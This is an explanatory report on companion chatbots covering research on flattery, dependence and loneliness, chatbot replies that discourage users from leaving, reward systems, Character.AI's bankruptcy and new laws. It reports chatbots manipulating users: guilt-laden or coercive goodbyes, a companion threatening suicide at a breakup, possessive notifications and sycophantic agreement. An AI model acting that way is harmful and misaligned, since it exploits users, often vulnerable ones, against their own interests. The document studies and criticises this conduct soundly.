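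People who chose to use ChatGPT more, regardless of their group, had worse results on all four measures. In the first version of their paper, Fang and colleagues adjusted for people's scores near the start of the study. The regression coefficients for daily time using ChatGPT were 0.10 for dependence, 0.04 for problematic use, 0.03 for loneliness and −0.05 for social contact.

The trial didn't randomise how much people used ChatGPT, so these figures don't establish that heavy use caused the harm. For example, someone whose relationship ended in the second week may have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Adjusting for initial loneliness doesn't solve this, because the change came later. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse than not using it.

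Dependence was low to begin with, averaging 1.45 on the scale from 1 to 5 after the first week. The average participant talked to the chatbot for about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28 minutes. The trial therefore provides little information about people who spend hours with a companion.

### Confiding in a companion

Surveys of companion users reach people who formed the habit on their own, but they lack random assignment. The best-known recent example is Yutong Zhang's research at Stanford, which first appeared as *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and was in *Nature Human Behaviour* by August 2026. Stanford University (2026) reports that the research used a survey of 1,131 users of Character.AI, where people can create characters and chat with them.

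One question asked users whether their main reason for using companion chatbots was help with tasks, entertainment or a social relationship, according to the published supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026). Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that people who turned to companions for emotional support had lower wellbeing if they had few people around them.

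A survey like this can show that people who confide in chatbots tend to feel worse, but not that confiding is the cause, because people who already feel bad and have few friends have more reason to confide in a chatbot. Stanford's summary nevertheless states that opening up to chatbots made some people feel worse, and Diyi Yang, who leads the research group, said that many people feel lonelier when they engage with AI. Either claim may be true, but the survey can't establish it.

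*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a longer study, partly addresses the order of events. It surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and tried to survey them again about a year later. It found that sustained companionship predicted lower wellbeing, and linked this to less contact with other people. Only 439 people, or 37%, answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why the others didn't reply. Even if everyone had replied, something else, such as illness or a move to a new city, could have both reduced people's social contact and kept them talking to a companion.

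The second survey also gives a rough measure of return. Of the 439 respondents, 108 had stopped using chatbots altogether, and the other three quarters were still using them after a year. People who had lost interest in chatbots may have been less willing to answer the survey. The number who stopped is evidence against the idea that companions trap nearly everyone who uses them.

### Chatbots that reduce loneliness

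Some experiments have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested Flourish, an AI app meant to improve wellbeing, in a randomised trial at several institutions. Loneliness fell over the semester in both groups, but faster among people who had the app. They also reported more positive feelings than the control group by the fourth week, and by the sixth the difference had grown to 0.33 standard deviations.

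Participants had to use Flourish twice a week, but on average they used it on three and a half days, and this extra use went along with better outcomes. People can return to an AI product often because it helps them, as OpenAI argues about ChatGPT. But Flourish's designers set out to improve wellbeing, and one can't assume that people return to an app designed to increase screen time for the same reason.

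Companions themselves may also help, at least for a while. Khazanah Research Institute's *AI Companionship I* cites research in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. This doesn't contradict the surveys, because a conversation can make a lonely evening better without making someone less lonely by the end of the year. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that the friendly chatbots improved people's mood after a conversation but not their health after a month.

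Effects may also differ from person to person. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2026) combined social media posts with 18 interviews. Companion users wrote more about grief and about other people, but also more about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Some interviewees used a companion to practise for real conversations, while others relied on it too much and withdrew. The near-zero averages in several of the trials could hide a similar mixture.

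### The dispute over addiction

Researchers disagree about whether heavy use of chatbots can be an addiction. Sceptics argue that there is too little evidence of harm to people's health, work or relationships, and that an ordinary habit shouldn't be treated as an illness. Others reply that some users describe trouble stopping, and that these users may go without help if researchers dismiss the problem. The research so far is fragmented and lacks clear definitions.

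The questionnaires are part of the difficulty. Researchers often adapt them from work on smartphones, games or human relationships. A person may score as dependent because she agrees that she would miss her chatbot, but people would also miss other useful things, such as a car. Attachment in the psychological sense involves more than fondness, such as turning to someone for safety when distressed. Kirk and colleagues use the word much more loosely, for a set of ratings that includes sadness when a conversation ends and willingness to share personal information.

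The researchers themselves doubt that addiction is the best description of what they found. People with a severe addiction continue despite harm, and the trial detected no harm from the friendly chatbots. They suggest that displacement may be a better description, meaning that chatbot use takes time from activities that would do people more good. That is plausible for someone who talks to a companion for four hours a day, but the trials so far haven't shown it. Neither flattery nor relationship-seeking measurably reduced people's contact with others.

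Most people who use companion chatbots seem to use them moderately. MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?* reports a survey in which 42% of companion users said they logged on a few times a week and 15% said they did so daily. More than nine in ten said their sessions lasted less than an hour. Averages and surveys like these can easily miss a small group in serious trouble, and the trials are poorly suited to finding one because their participants were carefully screened and monitored.

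The Science paper has "dependence" in its title but did not measure it directly.

### How strong is each link?

The evidence is strongest for the claim that flattery makes people prefer a chatbot. Several randomised experiments support this, and it holds when people can choose a neutral chatbot instead. The effect is best established for personal advice.

The evidence that people return to the chatbots they prefer is indirect. People say they would come back, and companies have found that some changes users like do bring them back. But Chai's results suggest that people can also return for reasons unrelated to flattery. The appeal of friendly chatbots also declined over time, so it is risky to infer a months-long habit from a preference expressed after ten minutes.

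The evidence is weakest for the link from return to dependence. Heavy users score higher on measures of dependence, but none of these studies randomly assigned people to heavy use, so heavy use could cause dependence or dependence could cause heavy use. The trials that changed the chatbot's behaviour found small increases in attachment and in people's willingness to rely on it, with no measurable loss of wellbeing within a month. These results give some reason for concern about long-term use, but they are stronger evidence against the claim that an ordinary user will quickly become dependent.

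A chatbot company could test all three links in one experiment. It could give a random group of consenting users a slightly less flattering version, count how often they and users of the current version return over six months without being paid to, and then ask everyone to go a week without the chatbot. Outside researchers would have the most trouble reaching enough people who already use a chatbot by choice, and companies already have access to them.

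## Companion apps that discourage leaving

Prepaid customers leave without telling the operator, but companion chatbot users often say goodbye before they close the app. The chatbot can then send one more message, which may keep them there.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked how common goodbyes are by searching past conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". At least one appeared in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, a chatbot from 2008, and in about 12% of those with the wellbeing app Flourish. Longer conversations were more likely to include a goodbye, and more than half of the longest ones did.

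### Replies to a goodbye

The researchers then tested six popular apps, using GPT-4o to play the user. After four messages from each side, the simulated user said something like "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 replies to these goodbyes from each app and picked out by hand those they considered emotionally manipulative.

| App | Manipulative replies | Ads in the app at the time |
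|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57% | Yes |
| Replika | 31% | No |
| Character.AI | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average was 37% for the five apps other than Flourish. The manipulative replies fell into six types, and some replies fitted more than one:

- suggesting that the user is leaving too soon (34%)
- implying that the chatbot will suffer if the user goes (21%)
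- pressing the user to answer a question (20%)
- hinting at something worth staying for (16%)
- describing physical restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm (13%)
- carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye (3%).

"Manipulative" is a strong word for some of these messages. The most common type was mild, such as "You're leaving already?", which a friend might well say. A message telling the user that the app exists only for her is harder to excuse.

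The audit also can't show where the replies come from. A company may have trained its model to write them or instructed it to, or the model may have learned them from romantic fiction. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and the people who created those characters may have wanted some of them to be possessive.

Chai had trained its chatbot to avoid replies that end a session, yet it had the lowest rate of the five companion apps, so this kind of training does not easily explain the differences between them. The rates do not closely follow advertising either, though six apps are too few to reveal much of a pattern.

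### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. They didn't know they would be paid for the extra time.

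In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange on a fictional company's app that ended with either one of the same manipulative replies or a neutral one. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using the app and to speak badly of it.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages | Wish to stop using the app | Bad word of mouth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
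| Plain or neutral | 16 | 0.2 | 46 | 35 |
| Has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 | 36 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 | 67 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 | 52 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 | 1.0 | 48 | 39 |
| Needs the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 | 62 |

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than a plain goodbye. The most effective was the promise of one more thing to say, which produced about 16 times as many further messages, though this amounted to only between three and four messages and 82 seconds.

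People's ratings suggest that they stayed because the promise of one more thing made them curious, not because they were enjoying themselves. Guilt explained none of the effects. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer, presumably because they told the chatbot off and left.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and 43% of participants replied politely, some even after Jessie had "grabbed" them. Another wrote, less gently, "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol". Much of the extra engagement therefore came from people trying to leave a second time, which a company that counts only messages would record as a success.

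The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of manipulation. A plain goodbye closes the conversation, while most of the other replies ask a question or leave something unsaid. A harmless question about someone's evening plans might also have kept people for a minute, but the experiment didn't test one.

In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the promise of one more thing worked as well after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. It raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100 and left enjoyment unchanged at about 57. But neither chat was long enough to form a relationship, and a plea not to leave may work much better on someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

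Across a whole app, the direct gain in time is probably tiny. Suppose 12% of conversations include a goodbye, 37% of those goodbyes get a manipulative reply, and each such reply holds the user for an extra 44 seconds, the average for the five types. The gain per conversation is then

0.12 × 0.37 × 44 = 2 seconds.

The estimate is rough because these figures come from different chatbots and the ten-minute limit ruled out very long returns. It still suggests that a company that wants longer conversations would gain far more by changing the chatbot's ordinary replies, as Chai did, than by discouraging users from leaving.

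### What a clinging reply costs the company

The ratings in the table show that needy and coercive replies can backfire. These replies raised people's wish to stop using the app by 24 to 28 points and made people more likely to think the company deserved to be sued. The promise of one more thing did not measurably worsen any of these ratings, although people recognised it as somewhat manipulative.

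A company that tracked both time spent in the app and user complaints would therefore drop the messages in which the chatbot grabs the user's arm and keep the teasing ones, much as OpenAI withdrew only GPT-4o's most obvious flattery.

These are opinions about a single exchange on an app that nobody had used. None of the experiments measured whether people came back the next day, so even the teasing reply could lower retention, as the South American phone operator's calls did.

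### Coins, levels and daily rewards

Companion apps also use rewards that look much more like a top-up bonus. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined five popular apps as they were in November 2025. They opened new accounts, followed the same script in each app, bought a subscription and recorded what the app showed them.

Replika, Linky and Paradot give users in-app currency the first time they open the app each day. Linky puts this reward on its subscription page, so people who collect it also see the prices. Linky and Paradot also give users in-app currency for turning on notifications.

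Like Cell C's three-day bonus, a daily reward gives people a reason to return by a deadline. The user has less to lose, since staying away means missing only a few coins that she hasn't paid for. A streak would put more pressure on her because missing one day resets the count of consecutive days, which could erase weeks of effort.

Each of the five apps has its own currency, which users can spend on things such as items for the character or better AI-generated content. Like bonus airtime, these currencies make prices hard to judge. They can also leave users with a balance too small to spend, which gives them a reason to come back and earn or buy a little more.

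Linky, Paradot and Replika assign levels to the user's "relationship" with a character, and certain activities raise the level. Higher levels unlock features such as greater intimacy. Unlike coins that buy more messages, which are just an access incentive, levels reward the user by changing how the character treats them. Prepaid phone service has no real equivalent, because an operator can't change how a customer's friends treat her when she tops up.

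Companion apps can use affection as a reward without training the model to retain users. The company can write a rule instructing the same model to be more intimate at level ten than at level two.

Some apps also involve the character in sales. In Replika, the companion appears behind the subscription offer and responds warmly when the user buys it something. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) includes an interview with a woman whose AI boyfriend on an app called BIMOBIMO would block her during arguments, so she had to win him back. These arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and she had to pay for more.

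That is similar to running out of airtime in the middle of a difficult call. A company that charges for messages earns more when a user keeps arguing with the chatbot than when the user is content and stops writing. The woman's account doesn't establish that the company planned the arguments, but the company would have little financial reason to stop them.

One of the five apps, Nomi, had no levels, games or shop, but its character still pleaded with the researchers to stay when they said they would delete the app. Across the apps, Rauh and colleagues counted 276 examples of "dark patterns", meaning designs that benefit the company at the user's expense. They sometimes disagreed about what qualified, such as coins for inviting a friend. They recorded only what the apps offered, so their work can't show whether daily coins bring anyone back. Most of the offers in the large Middle Eastern phone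 study made no clear difference to spending, which is a reason not to assume that these rewards work.

### When the chatbot writes first

Rauh and colleagues left each app unused for four hours and then for 25 to see what it would send. Every app encouraged regular visits, for example through notifications or a character that seemed worried about the user's absence. Linky sent dozens of notifications a day, most of them sexually suggestive. Turning off the notifications involved at least four settings on two screens.

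Chen and Hiniker describe a 21-year-old woman who had an AI companion on Character.AI. While she was visiting her real boyfriend in his city, she got notifications from the companion asking where she was and why she was with someone else, and claiming "I could be better." She didn't like these messages.

The Australian phone trial also sent unprompted messages to people who might stop using the service, but it offered them free credit, which is quite different from what the companion apps offer.

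| | Australian operator's text | Character.AI notification |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | A customer facing suspension within a week | A woman visiting her boyfriend |
| What it offered | Free phone credit | The companion's attention |
| What she had to do | Reply "Yes" | Open the app and answer |
| Deadline | Seven days | None |
| Main cost to the company | The credit | Computing, if she answered |

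The phone customer could easily judge whether she wanted the credit. The app's notification worked by presenting a hurt companion whom the woman could soothe by replying. The message itself introduced the hurt, and it offered her nothing she couldn't already get by opening the app.

An operator also has to give something away each time a customer accepts an offer, so it has reason to choose recipients carefully. A chatbot company can send such notifications almost for free. The main limit on how many it sends may be that people stop responding, as phone customers did when they received frequent offers.

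Chatbots can also prolong a conversation that has reached a natural end. A 19-year-old told his companion on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that he felt down, and later that its words had helped. It asked him to describe the better feeling and offered to keep sweet-talking him. He still ended the relationship within three months.

In the most disturbing case in the interviews, a Character.AI user tried to break up with her companion, and it wrote that it would kill itself. Another user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a novel that the woman hadn't read. She too left anyway, but she was afraid to try another companion.

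The interviews provide some evidence that agreement brings people back. One woman said she turned to her companion more often because she could count on it to take her side against her boyfriend. Another trusted hers more, and asked for its judgment more often, after it told her that giving up when things got hard was a smart way to protect herself. But these are two people's recollections, from a study of 16 young adults who had all had romantic relationships with chatbots. Others in the study returned for realistic pictures or explicit images.

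### Grief after an update

People who stay with a companion can still lose it if the company changes the model. In *Chatbot attachment issues*, a Harvard Gazette article, Boles (2026) describes how Julian De Freitas, who also led the research on goodbyes, studied users' reactions to two such changes. In February 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5.

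De Freitas and his colleagues analysed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, comparing the 30 days before each update with the 30 days after. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Some users wrote that their chatbot was gone or had become someone else. Among posts that expressed such a loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

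Reddit users are not typical users, and sad language in their posts does not establish that they had a mental health condition. Replika had also removed a feature that subscribers were paying for, so some of the anger may have been ordinary dissatisfaction with value for money.

Even so, the posts suggest that some people would find it hard to switch companions, since a new one would know nothing about them. One former Replika user told Chen and Hiniker that she grew fonder of her companion as it learned about her. A man they interviewed wanted to leave the companion app Kindroid but went back because the characters seemed so lifelike.

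Some people find switching easier. Another man had used Replika, Nomi and Kindroid, and compared their pictures the way a prepaid customer might compare data bundles.

Users' grief over losing a model such as GPT-4o also gives a company a commercial reason not to correct a chatbot's popular but flattering personality, even if the company never intended users to become attached. It could reduce the harm by announcing changes early and making them gradually, though OpenAI announced GPT-5 in advance and negative posts still rose.

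### Character.AI's heavy use and small revenue

Character.AI is a good test of whether heavy use can support a business. Two former Google researchers founded the company, and investors valued it at $1 billion in March 2023, soon after users had sent its characters a billion messages in one month. In August 2024, Google paid about $2.7 billion to license its technology and rehired the founders. *一家AI明星公司申请破产* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that a later chief executive put its monthly audience at more than 20 million. Users averaged 75 minutes a day on the platform, but annual revenue was running at only a little over $30 million.

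On 12 October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from a court declaration by the chief executive at the time, Colin Adams, as reported by 404 Media:

| | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January to August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Subscription revenue, best month | $2.8 million |
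| All revenue, best month | $5.3 million |
| Loss, August 2026 | $8–9 million |

If the company still had 20 million monthly users in 2026, it spent about 35 cents a month on computing for each user and took in about 27 cents per user in its best month. It also had to pay salaries and legal bills, and its computing costs rose with every conversation, as PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) points out.

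The company also faced lawsuits from families who blamed its chatbots for teenagers' suicides and self-harm, and it settled several of them in 2026. In late 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025). It probably lost some of its most devoted users as a result. But Koebler (2026) reports in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that the company itself described the business as unsustainable even without the legal costs.

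So heavy use was enough to attract investors but not to cover the company's costs. A companion app may still be able to make money from engagement. Character.AI introduced advertising in its app only in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company's monthly ad revenue grew from $0.5 million to $2.5 million in 13 months. Chai, which has a similar product, reports revenue of $100 million a year, compared with $64 million for Character.AI if every month matched its best. Chai has not said whether it makes a profit.

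Character.AI may not have planned to profit from each longer conversation when its characters clung to users who said goodbye. The app had no ads when De Freitas and colleagues tested it, so every extra minute with a free user cost the company money unless that user later subscribed. The company may have wanted high usage figures to show investors, or its characters may have clung to users simply because characters in romantic stories do.

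Character.ai said in October that it would close if nobody made a suitable bid, which would have taken away every user's companion at once. In December it announced a buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had bid more than $32 million. Disney separately won a licence to some of Character.ai's technology and certain other assets for $20 million, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The two bids total about 5% of the company's 2023 valuation.

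State attorneys general have opposed the sale of users' data. They say the data includes chat histories from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of which belong to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

### How companies defend their designs

Character.AI presented its product as interactive entertainment. In a lawsuit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) quotes its description of the product as a place to "connect, learn, and tell stories." Viewed as entertainment, a jealous character is part of the story, and users who dislike the character can choose another.

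This defence is reasonable when an adult knowingly picks a possessive character. It is weaker for the woman who had not read the novel, and weaker still for notifications, which reach people after they have stopped playing.

Other companies emphasise wellbeing. In their app store descriptions, Replika claims to improve mental wellbeing, Nomi to deepen relationships and Paradot to provide solace. Some users agree, including a 20-year-old with autism who told Chen and Hiniker that his companion's understanding helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. De Freitas says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself and can make people more resilient.

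Character.AI has said that safety remained a priority throughout the sale, and it directed users upset by the bankruptcy to sources of support. That was considerate, but it is irrelevant to whether a character should beg someone to stay.

Daily coins are easier to defend, for much the same reason as small airtime bundles. They may let people who can't afford a subscription use some of the paid features. Begging users to stay has no such benefit, and an app can comfort people without it, as Flourish did in all 200 of its replies. Flourish sells wellness rather than romance, though, and some people may want a romantic companion that protests when they leave. A company could offer that as a setting that is off by default.

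## Laws on engagement and dependence in companion chatbots

An earlier version of California's SB 243, a 2025 bill by state senator Steve Padilla, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop companion chatbots from giving users rewards "at unpredictable intervals or after an inconsistent number of actions" and from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". Legislators removed both requirements before passing the bill.

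### The clause California dropped

The bill's drafts, collected in CalMatters' *SB 243* (2025), show that the clause protected only minors until an amendment extended it to all users. A committee summary, California Legislature's *SB 243*, calls the first half of the clause a ban on a "variable reinforcement schedule", the psychological term for rewards that arrive unpredictably, as from a slot machine. Cell C's random gifts of free minutes in 2019 followed this kind of schedule.

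The first half of the clause, on unpredictable rewards, would not have covered most rewards in companion apps, such as daily coins, which arrive on a fixed schedule. The whole clause also applied only to what the chatbot does, so a company could have argued that coins were exempt because the app hands them out. The legislators seem to have had the chatbot's messages in mind. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) gives the example of a chatbot that writes "I miss you" to someone who has stopped using it.

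The second half was much broader. Read literally, it would have covered Chai's method of choosing replies that keep people talking, but also a language tutor that encourages daily practice.

Amendments of 4 September 2025 removed the clause. The floor analysis, California Legislature's *SB 243 (Padilla and Becker)* (2025), lists several protections that the amendments weakened but doesn't mention this one. The trade group TechNet had objected mainly to the bill's definitions, notices, audits and private lawsuits. The advocacy group Tech Oversight withdrew its support over the amendments, but its four main complaints did not include the removal of the clause.

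### What SB 243 requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill in October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), a company that offers a companion chatbot must:

- tell users that it is artificial, if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human
- maintain a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express such thoughts to crisis services
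- remind users it knows to be minors to take a break at least every three hours, and take measures against sexually explicit content
- report its crisis referrals to the state every year from July 2027.

Only the break reminder deals with how much people use a chatbot. It applies to long conversations, so a teenager who opens the app 20 times a day for five minutes at a time may never see it.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. Daily Journal's *SB 243 new safety rules for AI companion chatbots* notes that the law has no civil penalties.

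It is too early to judge the results. TechNet told legislators in 2026 that there was no empirical record of whether SB 243 was working. The reports due in 2027 will provide little information about engagement because they will cover crisis referrals and suicide protocols rather than time spent or return visits.

### Adam's Law

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 1119, which replaces part of SB 243. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, one of its authors, said in a press release from Assemblymember Wicks (2026) that chatbot platforms are "designed to create dependency". OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026).

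GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. From July 2027, companies that let children use a companion chatbot must take reasonable measures to stop it from doing any of 14 things to them. These include:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship"
- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
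- "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context".

The law also sets defaults that only a parent can change. The app must turn off push notifications and memory of past conversations, and limit use to an hour per session and two hours a day. The daily limit covers one company's chatbots, so a child with accounts at three companies could use them for six hours a day. Phone customers similarly use several SIMs to get around an operator's terms.

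The final text does not ban unpredictable rewards either, and daily coins remain legal. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked legislators to ban such rewards for children.

The new law also deletes SB 243's specific duties towards minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, and most California laws take effect on 1 January of the following year. The requirement for three-hour break reminders therefore appears to lapse in January 2027, six months before the new protections begin, unless another law covers that period.

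### From sycophancy to flattery

Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) describes an earlier draft of Adam's Law, which legislators considered in July. The draft defined "sycophantic" as validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". A chatbot was "excessively" sycophantic only if it was also likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choices.

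Under the earlier wording, a prosecutor would have had to show that validation was meant to raise engagement or mainly had that effect. The effect would have been hard to prove, because published experiments have barely tested whether flattery brings people back. The final wording avoids this problem because a court can compare the praise with what the child wrote.

But the final wording covers less of what researchers call sycophancy. A chatbot can tell a girl, without any praise, that she was right to cut off a friend. Cheng and colleagues found that such endorsements changed people's judgment about as much in a machine-like tone as in a warm one. A company could comply by removing the compliments even if its chatbot still agreed with users just as often.

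### Washington and New York

Washington State's HB 2225, which regulates AI companion chatbots, was signed in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Hunton, *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). An amended version of the bill, *ESHB 2225* (Washington State Legislature), requires reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" that cause a chatbot to start or prolong an emotional relationship with a minor. These techniques include excessive praise, prompting a minor to return for companionship (Fisher Phillips, *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, 2026) and simulated distress (BillTrack50, 2026). Users can sue, and violations count as unfair or deceptive practices under the state's consumer protection law. Oregon also restricts manipulative engagement (Morgan Lewis, *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions*, 2026).

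Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* describes New York's S-3008C as one of the first companion chatbot laws. In June 2026 the state legislature passed a stricter bill, S9051B, and sent it to the governor. According to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild, the bill would ban outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy with the user" for users under 18. The summary mentions no exception for mild flattery. The attorney general would enforce the ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*.

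| Measure | Status | Words on engagement | What it targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 243, dropped clause | Removed in September 2025 | "encouraging increased engagement" | App design and answers |
| SB 243, as enacted | In force; duties to minors due to be replaced | "take a break" | App design |
| Adam's Law | Main duties start in July 2027 | "excessive praise or flattery" | App design and answers |
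| Washington HB 2225 | Starts in January 2027 | "manipulative engagement techniques" | Mainly answers |
| New York S9051B | Sent to the governor in mid-2026 | "flattery or sycophancy" | Answers |

None of these measures restricts ordinary access incentives, such as extra messages for returning each day. South Africa's airtime rules, by contrast, regulate when a bundle expires but not the service itself.

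The American restrictions on flattery also protect only minors, although the participants in the flattery experiments were adults. Under Adam's Law, an app that bars children must check ages but can still flatter its adult users. The advocacy group Oakland Privacy asked California to protect everyone.

### China and the European Union

In December 2025, China's internet regulator drafted broader rules for companies offering human-like AI services. The draft would bar these companies from making dependence a design goal. It also calls for a reminder after two hours of continuous use and would forbid emotional companions from obstructing users who want to leave. The last rule isn't limited to children, and it directly addresses the clinging replies that De Freitas and colleagues found.

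The European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to address addictive design and manipulative interfaces in consumer products generally. The Commission scheduled its proposal for late 2026, and the European Parliament and member states would then have to agree on a text, so the act is unlikely to bind chatbot companies for some time. Because it focuses on interfaces, it may cover coins and notifications better than a chatbot's flattering answers.

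### Questions about money and training

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to provide information about companion chatbots and children. It asked how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm. The commission issued the orders under its power to conduct studies, and such studies need not lead to a case against anyone. Companies should expect more such demands from state and federal regulators, according to Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* (2026).

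On 9 December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies including OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Chai. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes their claim that "sycophantic and delusional outputs are dark patterns", and lists their 16 requests. Several concern how a company trains and chooses its models, which the state laws mostly leave alone:

- Train the people who rate answers to follow a policy on sycophancy.
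- Test models for harmful sycophancy before release, and recall them if the problem can't be fixed.
- Separate decisions about model safety from efforts to raise revenue.
- Judge executives on safety as well as on user growth or revenue.

If OpenAI had followed the letter's second and third requests in April 2025, it might not have released the GPT-4o update that flattered users. However, the letter has no legal force. The states' later subpoena and lawsuits against OpenAI have more force, but they aren't evidence that any company changed its training because of the letter.

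### Proving that a chatbot flatters

An investigator can read the terms to confirm that bonus airtime expires after 24 hours. Several parts of Adam's Law are almost as easy to check. For example, an investigator can open a child's account and see whether the app sends notifications or ends the session after an hour.

Flattery is harder to prove, because one gushing answer may be an accident and a child may have earned the praise. An investigator would need many answers and some way to separate flattery from warmth. One method would be to submit good and bad work and compare the praise. In this invented example, two chatbots each receive 100 strong school essays and 100 weak ones:

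| | Strong essays called excellent | Weak essays called excellent |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot A | 80 | 75 |
| Chatbot B | 80 | 20 |

Both A and B are generous to good writers, but A's praise hardly depends on the work. A's 5-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points, so the test can't show that A distinguishes good essays from bad. B could use equally kind language with everyone and still pass, because the test counts only the verdict on the essay.

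This method works less well for personal advice, where nobody can say in advance which decision deserves praise. Comparing the answers a chatbot gives each person in a quarrel would help, but it would reveal unwarranted agreement, whereas Adam's Law prohibits only flattery.

The chatbot may also behave differently with the investigator than it did with the child. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found more inappropriate agreement when models had a description of the user, and a new test account has no history to provide one. Turning off memory for children should reduce this problem. A chatbot may also behave badly only towards susceptible users, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues, and a test account may not resemble such a user's account.

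The law requires companies to take "reasonable measures", so a chatbot's flattery of children doesn't by itself prove a violation. The company can argue that it tested for flattery and reduced it. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $15,000 for an intentional one. For 10,000 children, the maximum would be $50 million or $150 million. Whether a violation counts as intentional may depend on internal records, such as those of an A/B test in which managers saw that a version was flattering and released it anyway.

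Families have more to prove, because they must show that a violation caused actual harm. Emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious distress. The trials so far found small average effects in adults, which would do little to prove that a violation harmed a particular child.

Independent audits could make some of this evidence available. Companies must have their first audit by 2029, or before launch for chatbots released later, and the auditor must describe how the company tested its safeguards. However, the public will see only a summary, and legislators dropped a plan to give researchers access to audit data. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032, so a companion chatbot company of Chai's size could admit children for years without an audit.

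### Objections from industry

The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), a letter from a coalition of trade groups, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The coalition later argued that "sycophantic" was a pejorative term with a subjective definition, and asked for a list of specific prohibited conduct instead. Legislators partly agreed and removed the term. Whether praise is "disproportionate" is still a matter of judgment, but courts often apply such standards, and the essay test suggests that the clearest cases are measurable.

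Companies also object that the definition of a companion chatbot is too broad. It includes any chatbot that can meet a user's "social needs" and sustain a relationship, with exceptions such as bots used only for customer service. TechNet asked whether a practice job interview would count. Crowell's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* gives the example of a hotel's virtual concierge designed to be so likeable that guests keep chatting and book a longer stay.

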